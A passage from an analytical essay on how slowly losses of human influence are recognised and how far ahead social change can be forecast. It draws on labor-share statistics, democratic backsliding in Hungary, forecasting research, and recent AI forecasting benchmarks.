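The newest figures are lower still. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, gives an average of 55.5 percent since 2020, compared with 62.4 percent in the 1980s. Fortune (2026) reported 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) then reported a first estimate of 54.1 percent for the first quarter of 2026 and also called it the lowest on record. This implies that the Bureau had revised the 2025 figure upward. Quartz (2026) reported that the first-quarter figure was down to 53.7 percent by June.

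Popular Information's *A New Low for American Workers* (2026) gives a figure of 52.8 percent for the second quarter. The FRED database's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows the third quarter 1.6 percent below a year earlier.

Even a capable advisor could not tell from one quarter's total whether AI has begun to reduce people's share of income. The share fell by 0.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026, but a revision had already moved the first-quarter figure by 0.4 points, and earlier falls often reversed. Four or five years of lower figures would be stronger evidence. An advisor could shorten the wait by checking whether the falls are largest in the industries and occupations that use AI most.

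As a rough judgment, a better analyst using the records available at the time might have recognized the American decline around 2003 to 2005 instead of 2013. By then the technology boom had ended, the industry accounts showed how narrow the last rebound had been, and Blanchard and others had described similar falls abroad. Recognizing it in the early 1990s would have been much harder, because the temporary surge had not yet happened and a real recovery was still possible.

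Habit also lengthened the lag, because many economists assumed a constant labor share in other calculations. They had little reason to check the assumption because, as Elsby and colleagues showed, allowing for the decline hardly changed estimates of productivity growth.

### Governments that weaken their own checks

Democratic backsliding occurs when elected leaders weaken the institutions that could restrain or replace them. It now usually happens without a coup, in a form the political scientist Nancy Bermeo called executive aggrandizement in 2016. A government with a majority uses ordinary votes and appointments to change the rules for courts, broadcasters and elections, and most of these steps are lawful. People can still vote, but it becomes harder for them to remove the government.

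This loss has no natural unit, so researchers ask experts. V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, has data on 202 countries and territories since 1789, and more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts have contributed to it. They answer detailed questions, such as how far a government censors the media, and V-Dem combines the answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its Electoral Democracy Index covers the fairness of elections and the freedoms they depend on. Its Liberal Democracy Index adds checks on the executive and the rule of law.

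Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Democracy Report 2026* how V-Dem decides that a country is "autocratizing," or becoming less democratic. V-Dem first looks for yearly falls of more than 0.01 in the electoral index. If these add up to more than 0.1 over several years, they count as an episode, which V-Dem dates from when the decline began in earnest. A country that loses 0.05 a year therefore qualifies in about three years, while one that loses 0.012 a year needs about nine.

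These rules could also miss a very slow decline. A country that lost 0.009 a year for thirty years would lose 0.27 in total, more than the 0.218 the United States has lost on the liberal index since 2023, yet no single year would pass the first test. An advisor that relied on the list of episodes would miss this decline, but comparing the first and last scores would reveal it.

The 2026 report lists ten countries as autocratizing for the first time, which gives a rough measure of the lag. The median gap between the last year before the decline and 2025 was three and a half years. That last year was 2022 or later in half of the countries, but it was 2015 in Cambodia, where small yearly losses eventually passed the threshold, and 2012 in Croatia. These lags reflect revisions as well as the wait for data, because V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year with new experts, and past scores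 can change.

Nord and colleagues count 44 countries becoming less democratic in 2025, home to 41 percent of the world's people, and 18 becoming more democratic. The United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than fifty years. They count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, although the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95 because of measurement error.

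The size of the global decline depends on how countries are weighted. If every country counts equally, the average on the liberal index has fallen 10 percent from its 2012 peak and is back at its 1995 level. This decline became statistically significant only in 2020, eight years after the peak. If countries are weighted by population, the average peaked in 2003 and has since fallen 30 percent, to its 1978 level. India and other large countries account for much of the difference.

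### Whether the experts had changed

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2023), Little and Meng asked whether the decline was real. The main indices rely on expert judgment, so they collected indicators that depend less on it, such as how well ruling parties do in elections. Democracy Digest's *Democratic backsliding is real, but hard to measure* mentions two others, violations of term limits and the number of journalists killed. On these measures, Little and Meng found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. One possible explanation was that experts had become harsher judges because they kept hearing that democracy was in danger.

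Stricter standards would make experts see a loss where there was none, which is the reverse of the shifting baseline in the fisheries. Little and Meng also considered a second explanation, that leaders had turned to subtler methods. A ruling party that controls television may win by a modest margin without breaking a term limit or threatening a reporter's life. Both explanations predict the same gap between expert scores and countable events, so more of either kind of data would not show which is right.

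Yana Gorokhovskaia of Freedom House, an American organization that publishes its own yearly ratings, replied in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024) that the difference came from the range of indicators. Freedom House also rates civil liberties, which may shrink while elections stay competitive. V-Dem scholars responded in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that every such project must balance full coverage of the concept against the risk of bias.

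In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried a compromise, using observable features of countries to predict experts' scores and then looking at the trend in the predictions. They found backsliding, but it began later and was milder than in some of the original indices.

Little and Meng (2024) stress in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that everyone in the debate agrees at least some countries are backsliding. Our World in Data (2022, updated April 2026) calls the global decline substantial but also uncertain and limited. So the dispute is mostly about the world average, and an advisor warning a particular country would do better to study that country's own laws and institutions.

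Invented cases like those Gary King's team used in China and Mexico could help separate the two explanations. V-Dem already asks some of its experts to rate invented countries, and if they scored the same description lower in 2025 than in 2012, that would mean their standards had tightened.

### Hungary, 2010 to 2020

Hungary's score on V-Dem's liberal index has fallen by 0.451 since 2009, the largest decline of any country now on V-Dem's list of autocratizers. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 percent of the vote in April 2010 and two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution. Fidesz limited the constitutional court's powers, passed a new media law and adopted a new constitution in April 2011, which took effect on 1 January 2012. It also lowered the retirement age for judges, which removed many senior judges at once. The European Union's highest court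 ruled against that change in November 2012, but most of the other changes were lawful.

Experts warned early. In January 2011, nine months after the election, the economist János Kornai wrote in a Hungarian newspaper that the country was no longer a democracy. In December 2011 Kim Lane Scheppele, a legal scholar at Princeton, published a detailed account of how the new constitution and its accompanying laws would entrench the ruling party.

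Reversal became much harder at almost the same time. Under the new constitution, a later government would need two-thirds of the seats to change laws on many subjects, and it would have to work with officials Fidesz had appointed to terms of nine or twelve years. The new electoral law also helped Fidesz keep two-thirds of the seats in 2014 with about 45 percent of the vote. Reversal was still possible, since a party that won two-thirds of the seats could rewrite the rules as Fidesz had done.

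Kornai warned about a year before the constitution took effect, and Scheppele two weeks before. General acceptance took much longer. Freedom House lowered Hungary from "free" to "partly free" in 2019, and V-Dem announced in 2020 that it was no longer a democracy, a change V-Dem now dates to 2018. These downgrades came about seven to nine years after the first expert warnings, and six or more years after the decline had become hard to reverse.

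The early experts had no better data than everyone else, but they read the laws and asked how each would work with the others. Scheppele later compared the result to Frankenstein's monster, because the government could defend almost every provision by pointing to a respectable democracy that had a similar one. An advisor that compared the provisions one by one with those of other countries would have found little wrong, but it could have reached Scheppele's conclusion from public documents by asking who could still remove the government, and by what vote.

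Countable indicators would have been almost useless in 2011, because the next national election was more than two years away, Hungarian prime ministers have no term limits, and the government was not killing journalists. V-Dem did not release its data until 2016. A better analyst probably could not have warned much earlier than Kornai, but might have made a stronger case to the people who doubted him.

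The doubters had some reason in 2011 to suspect that foreign critics were exaggerating, as they had seemed to do over Austria. In February 2000 fourteen European Union governments imposed diplomatic sanctions on Austria because a far-right party had joined its governing coalition. They lifted the sanctions seven months later, and Austrian voters continued to change their governments.

People also disagreed about whether the change was bad. Many Hungarians had voted for Fidesz because they wanted a decisive break with the previous governments and with what remained of communism. In 2014 Orbán said openly that he was building an "illiberal" state, so by then his supporters could accept the critics' description of the change and still approve of it. Better analysis could have shown them what they were giving up, such as the ability to remove him easily if they changed their minds, but they would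 still have had to decide whether it was worth it.

### How far the cases transfer to AI

The two lags had different causes. Rebounds and quirks in the data hid the trend in the labor share for years, and economists still disagree about definitions. A more capable analyst would have helped more with the labor share than in Hungary, where the evidence was public within months and most of the delay came from people doubting the critics and disagreeing about the value of what was being lost. The transport ministry has some of both problems, because its scores are noisy and its officials may think faster permits are worth a loss of control.

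In both cases, the people losing influence had reasons to complain and could still do so. American workers noticed that their raises were small, and unions employed economists to study pay. Hungarian opposition parties, judges and journalists lost positions because of the new laws and described those laws to outsiders, including officials in Brussels. Experts therefore had informants inside the institutions they studied. By contrast, an official who leaves the files to an AI system may have no grievance to report. If AI systems also write much of the news and draft the analyses that complainants rely on, real complaints could be harder to find or to tell apart from generated ones.

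The comparison also rests on only two cases, both unusually well documented. American statisticians have calculated the labor share for every quarter since 1947, and V-Dem's experts have scored countries back to 1789. Losses of influence without such records probably take longer to recognize, and some may never be noticed. But losses that people spotted and corrected within a year seldom become famous, so the well-known cases may make recognition look slower than it usually is.

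The cases also provide little evidence about faster change. Workers' share of income fell over decades, and Hungary's main legal changes came within two years. If AI took over a ministry's work in three years, a wait like the one the journal editor thought prudent would use up most of the time available to respond.

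## How far ahead social change has been forecast

To warn sooner, an advisor would have to forecast a loss before the transport ministry's scores fell. Detecting a change means judging whether existing data show that it has begun, and a patient observer with enough data will usually get this right eventually. Forecasting is less reliable because next year may bring something that this year's data don't reveal. An advisor that warned in the ministry's first year, before the scores had moved, would be relying on retirement dates, reports from other ministries and a theory of how people lose skills.

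Researchers disagree about how far ahead anyone can forecast social change. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes two camps. Radical skeptics think small accidents keep changing the course of history, so long-range forecasts succeed only by luck. Moderate meliorists expect some subjects to be predictable decades ahead and others hardly at all.

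### Forecasts that nobody can score

Few old forecasts can help to settle the argument. Luke Muehlhauser looked for long-range forecasts to evaluate but learned little from them, for reasons he gives in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. Many were too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts to come into use between 1972 and 1988 but didn't define "reliable". Few forecasters gave probabilities. Without them, a forecaster's record is hard to judge, because being right half the time is good for someone who claimed 50 percent confidence but poor for someone who claimed 90 percent. Muehlhauser could rarely compare a forecast with a simple alternative, such as extending the existing trend. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent studies had gone back to check the forecasts.

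A general warning that AI may weaken officials' judgment would be just as hard to score. But some old forecasts were precise enough to check. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and it was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and it reached about 370. Muehlhauser chose these as examples of precision, so they don't show how accurate such forecasts usually are. But both quantities change slowly for reasons that forecasters understand. For example, about half the people alive in 2000 had been born by 1975.

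The ministry's retirements are predictable for the same reason, since nearly everyone who will retire in the next ten years already works there. The ministers' response is much harder to forecast.

### Bombs and borders

The best evidence for long-range forecasting comes from questions that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, put to 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of border changes and secessions in 40 cases. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

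Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. In a later reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), they added a ranking score, which is the chance that a group gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it did not. Guessing would give 0.5.

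| Subject and forecasters | Average Brier score | Ranking score, 5 years ahead | Ranking score, 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation could tell likely from unlikely cases almost as well 25 years ahead as five. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other forecasters, and both groups got worse the further ahead they looked. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested in a commentary that proliferation is easier to forecast because its causes are more regular. A country needs certain technology, money and leaders with a motive to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many different local reasons.

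These results support the meliorists, but Tetlock and colleagues caution against relying on them too much. There were few participants, and they worked quickly, judging about one country a minute. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. The researchers had also chosen subjects that forecasters had a fair chance of predicting.

Those subjects also differ from gradual disempowerment in how they change. The study counts a variable as slow if it rarely changes, but a country tests a bomb on a particular day, and others notice. An advisor forecasting a loss of four points a year, by contrast, is predicting the speed of a continuous change.

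Participants also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates. If the risk stays constant, a 20 percent chance of an event within five years implies a 67 percent chance within 25 years. Most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10 percent chance within five years raised their estimates for longer periods too little. An AI advisor should be able to avoid that mistake easily.

### A year of public attitudes

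Forecasts of continuous social trends have a weaker record, even over one year. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments in which teams of scientists received monthly American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for each main party, political polarization and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams forecast the next 12 months. That November, 120 teams used newer data to forecast the next six months.

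The organizers compared the scientists' forecasts with three simple methods: the historical average, a straight line extended from past data, and a random walk, in which each month starts from the last and moves by chance. The scientists beat all three on one of the 12 measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. They were no more accurate on average than 802 members of the public, though they did better on four measures. Even among the five best forecasts for each measure, a straight line had smaller errors about half the time.

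The first year of the pandemic was unusually hard to forecast. Public attitudes jumped in the spring of 2020 and then partly returned to normal, so forecasts for the first six months were worse than those for the next six. The scientists might have done better in a calmer year, but a period of rapid AI adoption may not be calm either.

Forecasting teams did better when they used past data, kept their statistical models simple, or included someone who had published on the subject. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. A minister should therefore give little weight to how certain an advisor sounds, and ask how its forecast compares with a straight-line projection from the last few years of data.

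### Predicting lives

Forecasters might do better with far more data about each case. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested this using data from a study that had followed thousands of American families since a child's birth around 2000. They gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected up to the child's ninth birthday, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams could train their models on the actual outcomes for half of the families, which made the task easier than a true forecast.

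The researchers scored predictions on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables, including the mother's education, did almost as well. The entries' predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so their agreement was not evidence of accuracy.

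People have read too much into this result. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that it does not show lives to be inherently unpredictable, since larger datasets and more informative variables might help with some outcomes. But more recent work has not found much improvement. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) found that outcomes in many areas of life were hard to predict, and that machine learning did little better than a simple procedure. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title despite adding records that covered a whole population.

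Societies may be easier to predict than individual lives, because many individual accidents cancel out in a large group. An insurer cannot tell which of its customers will die next year but can estimate quite well how many will. Similarly, an advisor might forecast how many of 100 ministries will lose their ability to check the system's work, without knowing which ones. But a citizen's own national government is a single case, so forecasting what will happen to it is more like forecasting one person's life.

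### What a better forecaster could not fix

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families and interviewed them. They organized their findings with a standard formula that splits the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²].

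Here *Y* is the outcome, *X* is everything the forecaster can observe, and *f*(*X*) is the prediction. The variance term is irreducible error, which arises because cases that look the same to the forecaster turn out differently. The last term is learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for such cases.

Suppose 50 ministries look identical to an advisor in year one, and 30 of them have lost control by year ten. The best forecast for each is 60 percent, which gives an average Brier score of 0.24. An advisor that forecasts 80 percent for each scores 0.28. A more capable advisor could remove the extra 0.04, but to get below 0.24 it would need information that distinguishes the ministries.

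Some of that information may be unrecorded, or recorded only in rough categories. An advisor could ask for better records, which might help a good deal in a ministry that has never tested its officials. But no small set of missing variables emerged from the interviews that would have greatly improved the predictions.

Other information does not exist yet when a forecast is made. One girl in the study, whom Lundberg and colleagues call Bella, had a stable early childhood, but her father died after the last survey the forecasting teams could use, and she later dropped out of school. Charles, who attended an online school, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4. His reported average was 1.75 because he was working in the basement that term and often played video games there. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

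Small events matter more when a system amplifies them. Edward Lorenz, an American meteorologist, found in 1961 that rounding one number in a computer model of the weather from 0.506127 to 0.506 eventually produced entirely different weather. If errors double every *d* days, a forecast with a starting error *e* stays useful until the error reaches some limit *L*, after

*d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*L*/*e*) days.

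If forecast errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere ten times more precisely extends a weather forecast by only about six and a half days. Nobody knows whether errors in social forecasts grow this regularly, but very small differences have decided some political events. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. A forecaster in 1995 could not have known who would be appointing American officials in 2001, however much data he had.

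Forecasters can predict broad patterns in a system without being able to predict its details. Meteorologists cannot say whether it will rain in Berlin on a given day next July, but they can be confident that July will be warmer than January. Similarly, an advisor that cannot foresee who will be minister in year six might still foresee what most ministers would do when the treasury demands savings and they have a system that works.

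### Warnings that make themselves false

Forecasting social change differs from forecasting the weather or the motion of planets because people react to forecasts. The sociologist Robert Merton described self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948. In his best-known example, which Jedlička applies to reactions to AI, a sound bank fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Merton also described predictions that lead people to prevent what was predicted. In 1936 he had suggested that Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers helped spread the labor organizations that made the forecast less accurate.

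A useful warning is meant to help prevent what it predicts. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and by 2023 there were nine nuclear-armed states. That count cannot show whether Kennedy overestimated how many countries wanted the bomb or whether warnings like his helped to stop them.

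Suppose the ministry has an 80 percent chance of losing its bridge engineers if nobody warns it, and that it tries harder to train successors when it hears a higher probability. Suppose also that when the advisor announces a probability *p*, the true chance becomes 0.8 − 0.6*p*. Announcing 80 percent then lowers the chance to 32 percent, so the forecast looks badly wrong. Only an announcement of 50 percent is accurate, since 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a correct public forecast of this kind always exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast.

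Ministries often don't adjust their response gradually as a forecast rises. Suppose this one starts a training program only if the advisor announces a chance of 60 percent or more, and the program cuts the chance from 80 percent to 10. Any announcement of 60 percent or more would then be too high, and any lower one would be too low. Even an advisor that understood the ministry perfectly could not announce a correct number.

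In the smooth example, an accurate forecast exists, but an inaccurate one is more useful because the ministry is safer after hearing 80 percent than after hearing 50 percent. An honest advisor can avoid this conflict by giving conditional forecasts, such as an 80 percent chance of losing the engineers without a training program and a 10 percent chance with one. The political scientist Paul Poast argued in his commentary on Tetlock's study that policymakers need to know what would raise or lower a risk more than they need to know its current level.

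Conditional forecasts are harder to score because only one of the conditions comes about. Suppose a forecast gives a ministry an 80 percent chance of losing its engineers if it does not train successors, and a 10 percent chance if it does. If the ministry trains successors and keeps its engineers, the 10 percent forecast scores well, but nobody can check the 80 percent one. Researchers could look at ministries that ignored the same warning, but some may have ignored it because they already had plenty of young engineers, so their results may not show what would have happened to this ministry.

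In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction, a branch of machine learning that studies models whose predictions change the data on which developers later retrain them. Suppose the developer of the ministry's advisor keeps retraining it on results from ministries that acted on its warnings. After the advisor forecasts 80 percent, only 32 percent of them have losses, and retraining lowers the forecast to match. Ministries then take less action, losses rise to about 61 percent, and the forecast goes up again. The swings shrink until the forecast settles at 50 percent. With the 60 percent threshold, the forecast would keep alternating between 80 and 10 percent, and ministries would lose their engineers in every other round. A developer can avoid this by recording which ministries acted on each warning.

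### Choosing without a reliable forecast

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where people can measure the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they cannot. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, describes deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on how things work or on the probabilities of outcomes, and people may also disagree about how to value those outcomes. Gradual disempowerment fits all three parts of this description, since Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether owners would keep control, how probable each outcome is, and partly about what people should want.

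The method they proposed, now called robust decision-making, starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer model to test the plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They work out what the cases in which it fails badly have in common, change the plan and repeat the test. A water agency in southern California used the method in the 2000s. Its plan was vulnerable to a combination of less rain, less imported water and less rain soaking into the ground, so the agency could look for cheap precautions against that combination without deciding how probable it was.

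The ministry could compare three arrangements in the same way. The costs here are invented, in millions of dollars over 15 years.

| Arrangement | Nobody ever needs to replace the system | The ministry must replace it in year 12 | The ministry must replace it in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system writes every file | 10 | 60 | 90 |
| Officials write one file in twenty | 14 | 24 | 45 |
| Officials write every file | 40 | 40 | 40 |

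Analysts often compare plans by regret, the difference between a plan's cost in a given future and the cost of the best plan for that future. The regret is up to 50 million if the system writes everything, up to 30 million if officials do, and up to 5 million under the mixed arrangement. On average cost, handing everything over is justified only if the ministry is more than 90 percent sure it will never need to replace the system. Two officials who put that chance at 40 and 80 percent can still agree that it is below 90.

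The method cannot protect against a future that nobody thought to include, and a far-fetched future can dominate the results. Some decision theorists object that every choice implies probabilities anyway, so it would be better to state them. Here, choosing the mixed arrangement implies that the ministry is less than about 90 percent sure. But a rough upper limit is much easier to defend than an exact probability, and it may be enough to make the decision.

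Robust decision-making would suit an AI advisor that can test many futures with little effort but cannot predict which will happen. Using the model of the ministry, the advisor could tell the minister that full delegation fails badly whenever the ministry has to replace the system after its trainers have retired. It could add, from retirement dates, that the number of trainers will fall below five in year five.

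### States that can do without taxpayers

Some claims about how a society works may hold for decades, even if nobody can say when their consequences will arrive. In *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, Poast calls *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919) perhaps the classic example of an accurate long-range prediction. Keynes argued in the book that the Treaty of Versailles did nothing to make the defeated powers good neighbors, and Europe was at war again 20 years later. Tetlock and colleagues reply that even the shrewdest observer in 1919 could not have foreseen the rise of the Nazi party or the policy of appeasement. Keynes also made more exact economic predictions, some of which the French economist Étienne Mantoux later showed to be wrong. For example, Keynes expected European iron production to fall, but it was higher in 1929 than before the First World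 War.

Gradual disempowerment depends on a claim of this kind, that a state that no longer needs its people's taxes has less reason to heed them. Kulveit illustrated it with oil states. Political scientists call a state that lives largely on income from abroad, usually from oil, a rentier state. The economist Hossein Mahdavy developed the idea in 1970 using Iran as his example. Iran's oil income then rose enormously, but a revolution overthrew the shah in 1979. Even if the claim is right on average, it would have been a bad guide to Iran in the 1970s.

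In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross published a comparison of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. His evidence suggested that governments used oil money to keep taxes low, win support through spending and pay for security forces.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons confuse the effects of oil with those of other differences between the countries. The Gulf monarchies, for example, were not democracies before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries, some of them from the nineteenth century onward, and asked whether each became less democratic as its income from natural resources grew. They found no such tendency, and some of their results suggested that countries became more democratic.

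Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in 2014 and found that oil did hinder democracy, but only from around 1980. They explained that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. This fits the theory, since only money that reaches a government can free it from depending on taxes. It would be stronger evidence if the theory's defenders had predicted the date.

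Kevin Tsui tried to separate oil's effect on democracy from other influences by studying oil discoveries, which depend partly on geology and luck. He estimated in 2011 that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq originally had, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after 30 years.

On balance, the evidence favors the claim that oil wealth hinders democracy, though the effect is moderate, slow and dependent on circumstances. Oil also seems to do more to keep dictatorships in power than to bring down democracies. An advisor in 1975 could reasonably have forecast that dictatorships with a lot of oil would become democratic less often than other dictatorships over the next 40 years. The forecast would have been right overall but wrong about Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, and the advisor could not have said when any particular country would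 become democratic.

AI differs from oil in ways that make the forecast less certain. Oil money replaces taxes, but an oil state still employs many of its citizens as officials, teachers and soldiers. AI could replace their work too, which might make the effect larger. But a government that lived on taxes from a few AI companies would still have to please its taxpayers, the owners of those companies, so the theory predicts that influence would shift toward them.

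Theories about incentives can also mislead when they ignore constraints. Etel Solingen, a political scientist who commented on Tetlock's study, thinks many of the non-specialists reasoned that any threatened country able to build a nuclear bomb would do so. They gave Japan, South Korea and Taiwan higher chances of building one than the specialists did, and none of the three did. Domestic politics, sanctions and alliances mattered as well as threat and capability. An AI advisor that reasoned only from what governments need could overlook courts, habits and voters who expect to be heard.

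Parliament could require an annual vote before the government spends money it collects from AI companies, without waiting for scholars to settle the dispute about oil. The vote would take a few days of debate each year, and if Ross is right rather than Haber and Menaldo, it would preserve some of the influence over governments that taxpayers are losing.

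## What AI forecasters can do, and over what horizon

Until recently, AI systems could not match skilled human forecasters even a few months ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal cup on Metaculus, a forecasting website, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The cup's questions all settled within four months, and nobody has yet shown that the same skill extends to ten years, so a minister cannot yet assume that such a system could tell her what her ministry will look like in year ten.

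### The main tests

Metaculus runs the cups, as well as matches between bots and professional forecasters it selects. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who repeatedly finished near the top of tournaments that Philip Tetlock and his colleagues organized.

| Test | Questions | Horizon | Scoring | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
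| Metaculus Cup | News events and prices | Up to four months | Closeness to the answer, and for how long | AI first, second and fifth (September 2026) |
| Metaculus professionals against bots | Questions that Metaculus chooses | Within a quarter | Logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome | Professionals ahead by 20 points (mid-2025) |
| ForecastBench, market questions | Events listed on four prediction platforms | Until the event settles, mostly soon | Squared error, compared with the market's | Best AI system 76.6, superforecasters 75.6 (August 2026) |
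| ForecastBench, dataset questions | Movements in published statistics | A week to ten years, but mostly short so far | Squared error, adjusted for difficulty | 17 AI entries above the superforecasters (July 2026, preliminary) |

The cup's questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centers and what Brent crude oil would cost. Entrants whose forecasts were closest to the truth for longest earned the most points. This favors anyone who answers every question early and keeps updating, which is easier for a program than for a person with a job. The winner, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on his bot and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. His win may mean that most of the skill now comes from the underlying models, which anyone can rent, or that luck decides much of the order at the top. The human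 entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the startups, describes such results as more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions.

Bots have done less well in Metaculus's own matches. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, describes four quarterly contests, the last in mid-2025, in which a team of professionals and a team of the best bots forecast the same open questions. The bots lost by 11, 9, 18 and 20 points. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened, so a gap of 20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than the professionals did. In May 2026 the professionals still led every individual bot. Metaculus (2026) had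 projected in February that AI systems would overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

AI models caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench sooner than its organizers expected. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and projected parity for late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, the best of them from Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute cautions that it last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, so it has to compare people and machines on different questions, using a statistical adjustment that grows less reliable over time.

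### What a high score contains

ForecastBench scores forecasters on an index, 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the adjusted Brier score. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent has a Brier score of 0.25 and so gets 50 points, while one with perfect foresight gets 100.

On market questions, the adjustment subtracts the squared error of the market's own price. Forecasters see a market price from ten days before their answers are due. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that an entrant who submitted that price unchanged would have scored about 70.9 in August 2026. Cassi's system and the superforecasters scored only five or six points better than that. Of the 527 entries with enough settled questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

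ForecastBench also runs some basic models both with and without the price. The median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than answering 50 percent every time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same point. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main complaints are easy to check. The human scores come from one session in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on American interest rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market-based trackers.

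Copying a good market price is sensible if the aim is to be right, but no market gives a price for whether a transport ministry will still be able to check its own bridge programs in ten years. News helps with short-term questions too. The Metaculus review cites a live test in which removing a system's access to search made its Brier score 3.6 times worse. Telling the Future describes an AI forecaster that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. Few people would have the patience to do this, and it is an advantage when there are already signs of the answer, but in the ministry's first year no document contains news about year ten.

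### Beyond a year

Each dataset question in ForecastBench can require up to eight forecasts, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. The first round was in July 2024, so its three-year forecasts come due in July 2027 and its ten-year forecasts in 2034. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions settled so far skew toward the shortest horizons. By the time the longer-range forecasts can be scored, the models that made them will be years out of date.

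Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the British startup Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years. Competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously, and the 25-year study of nuclear weapons and borders tested only people.

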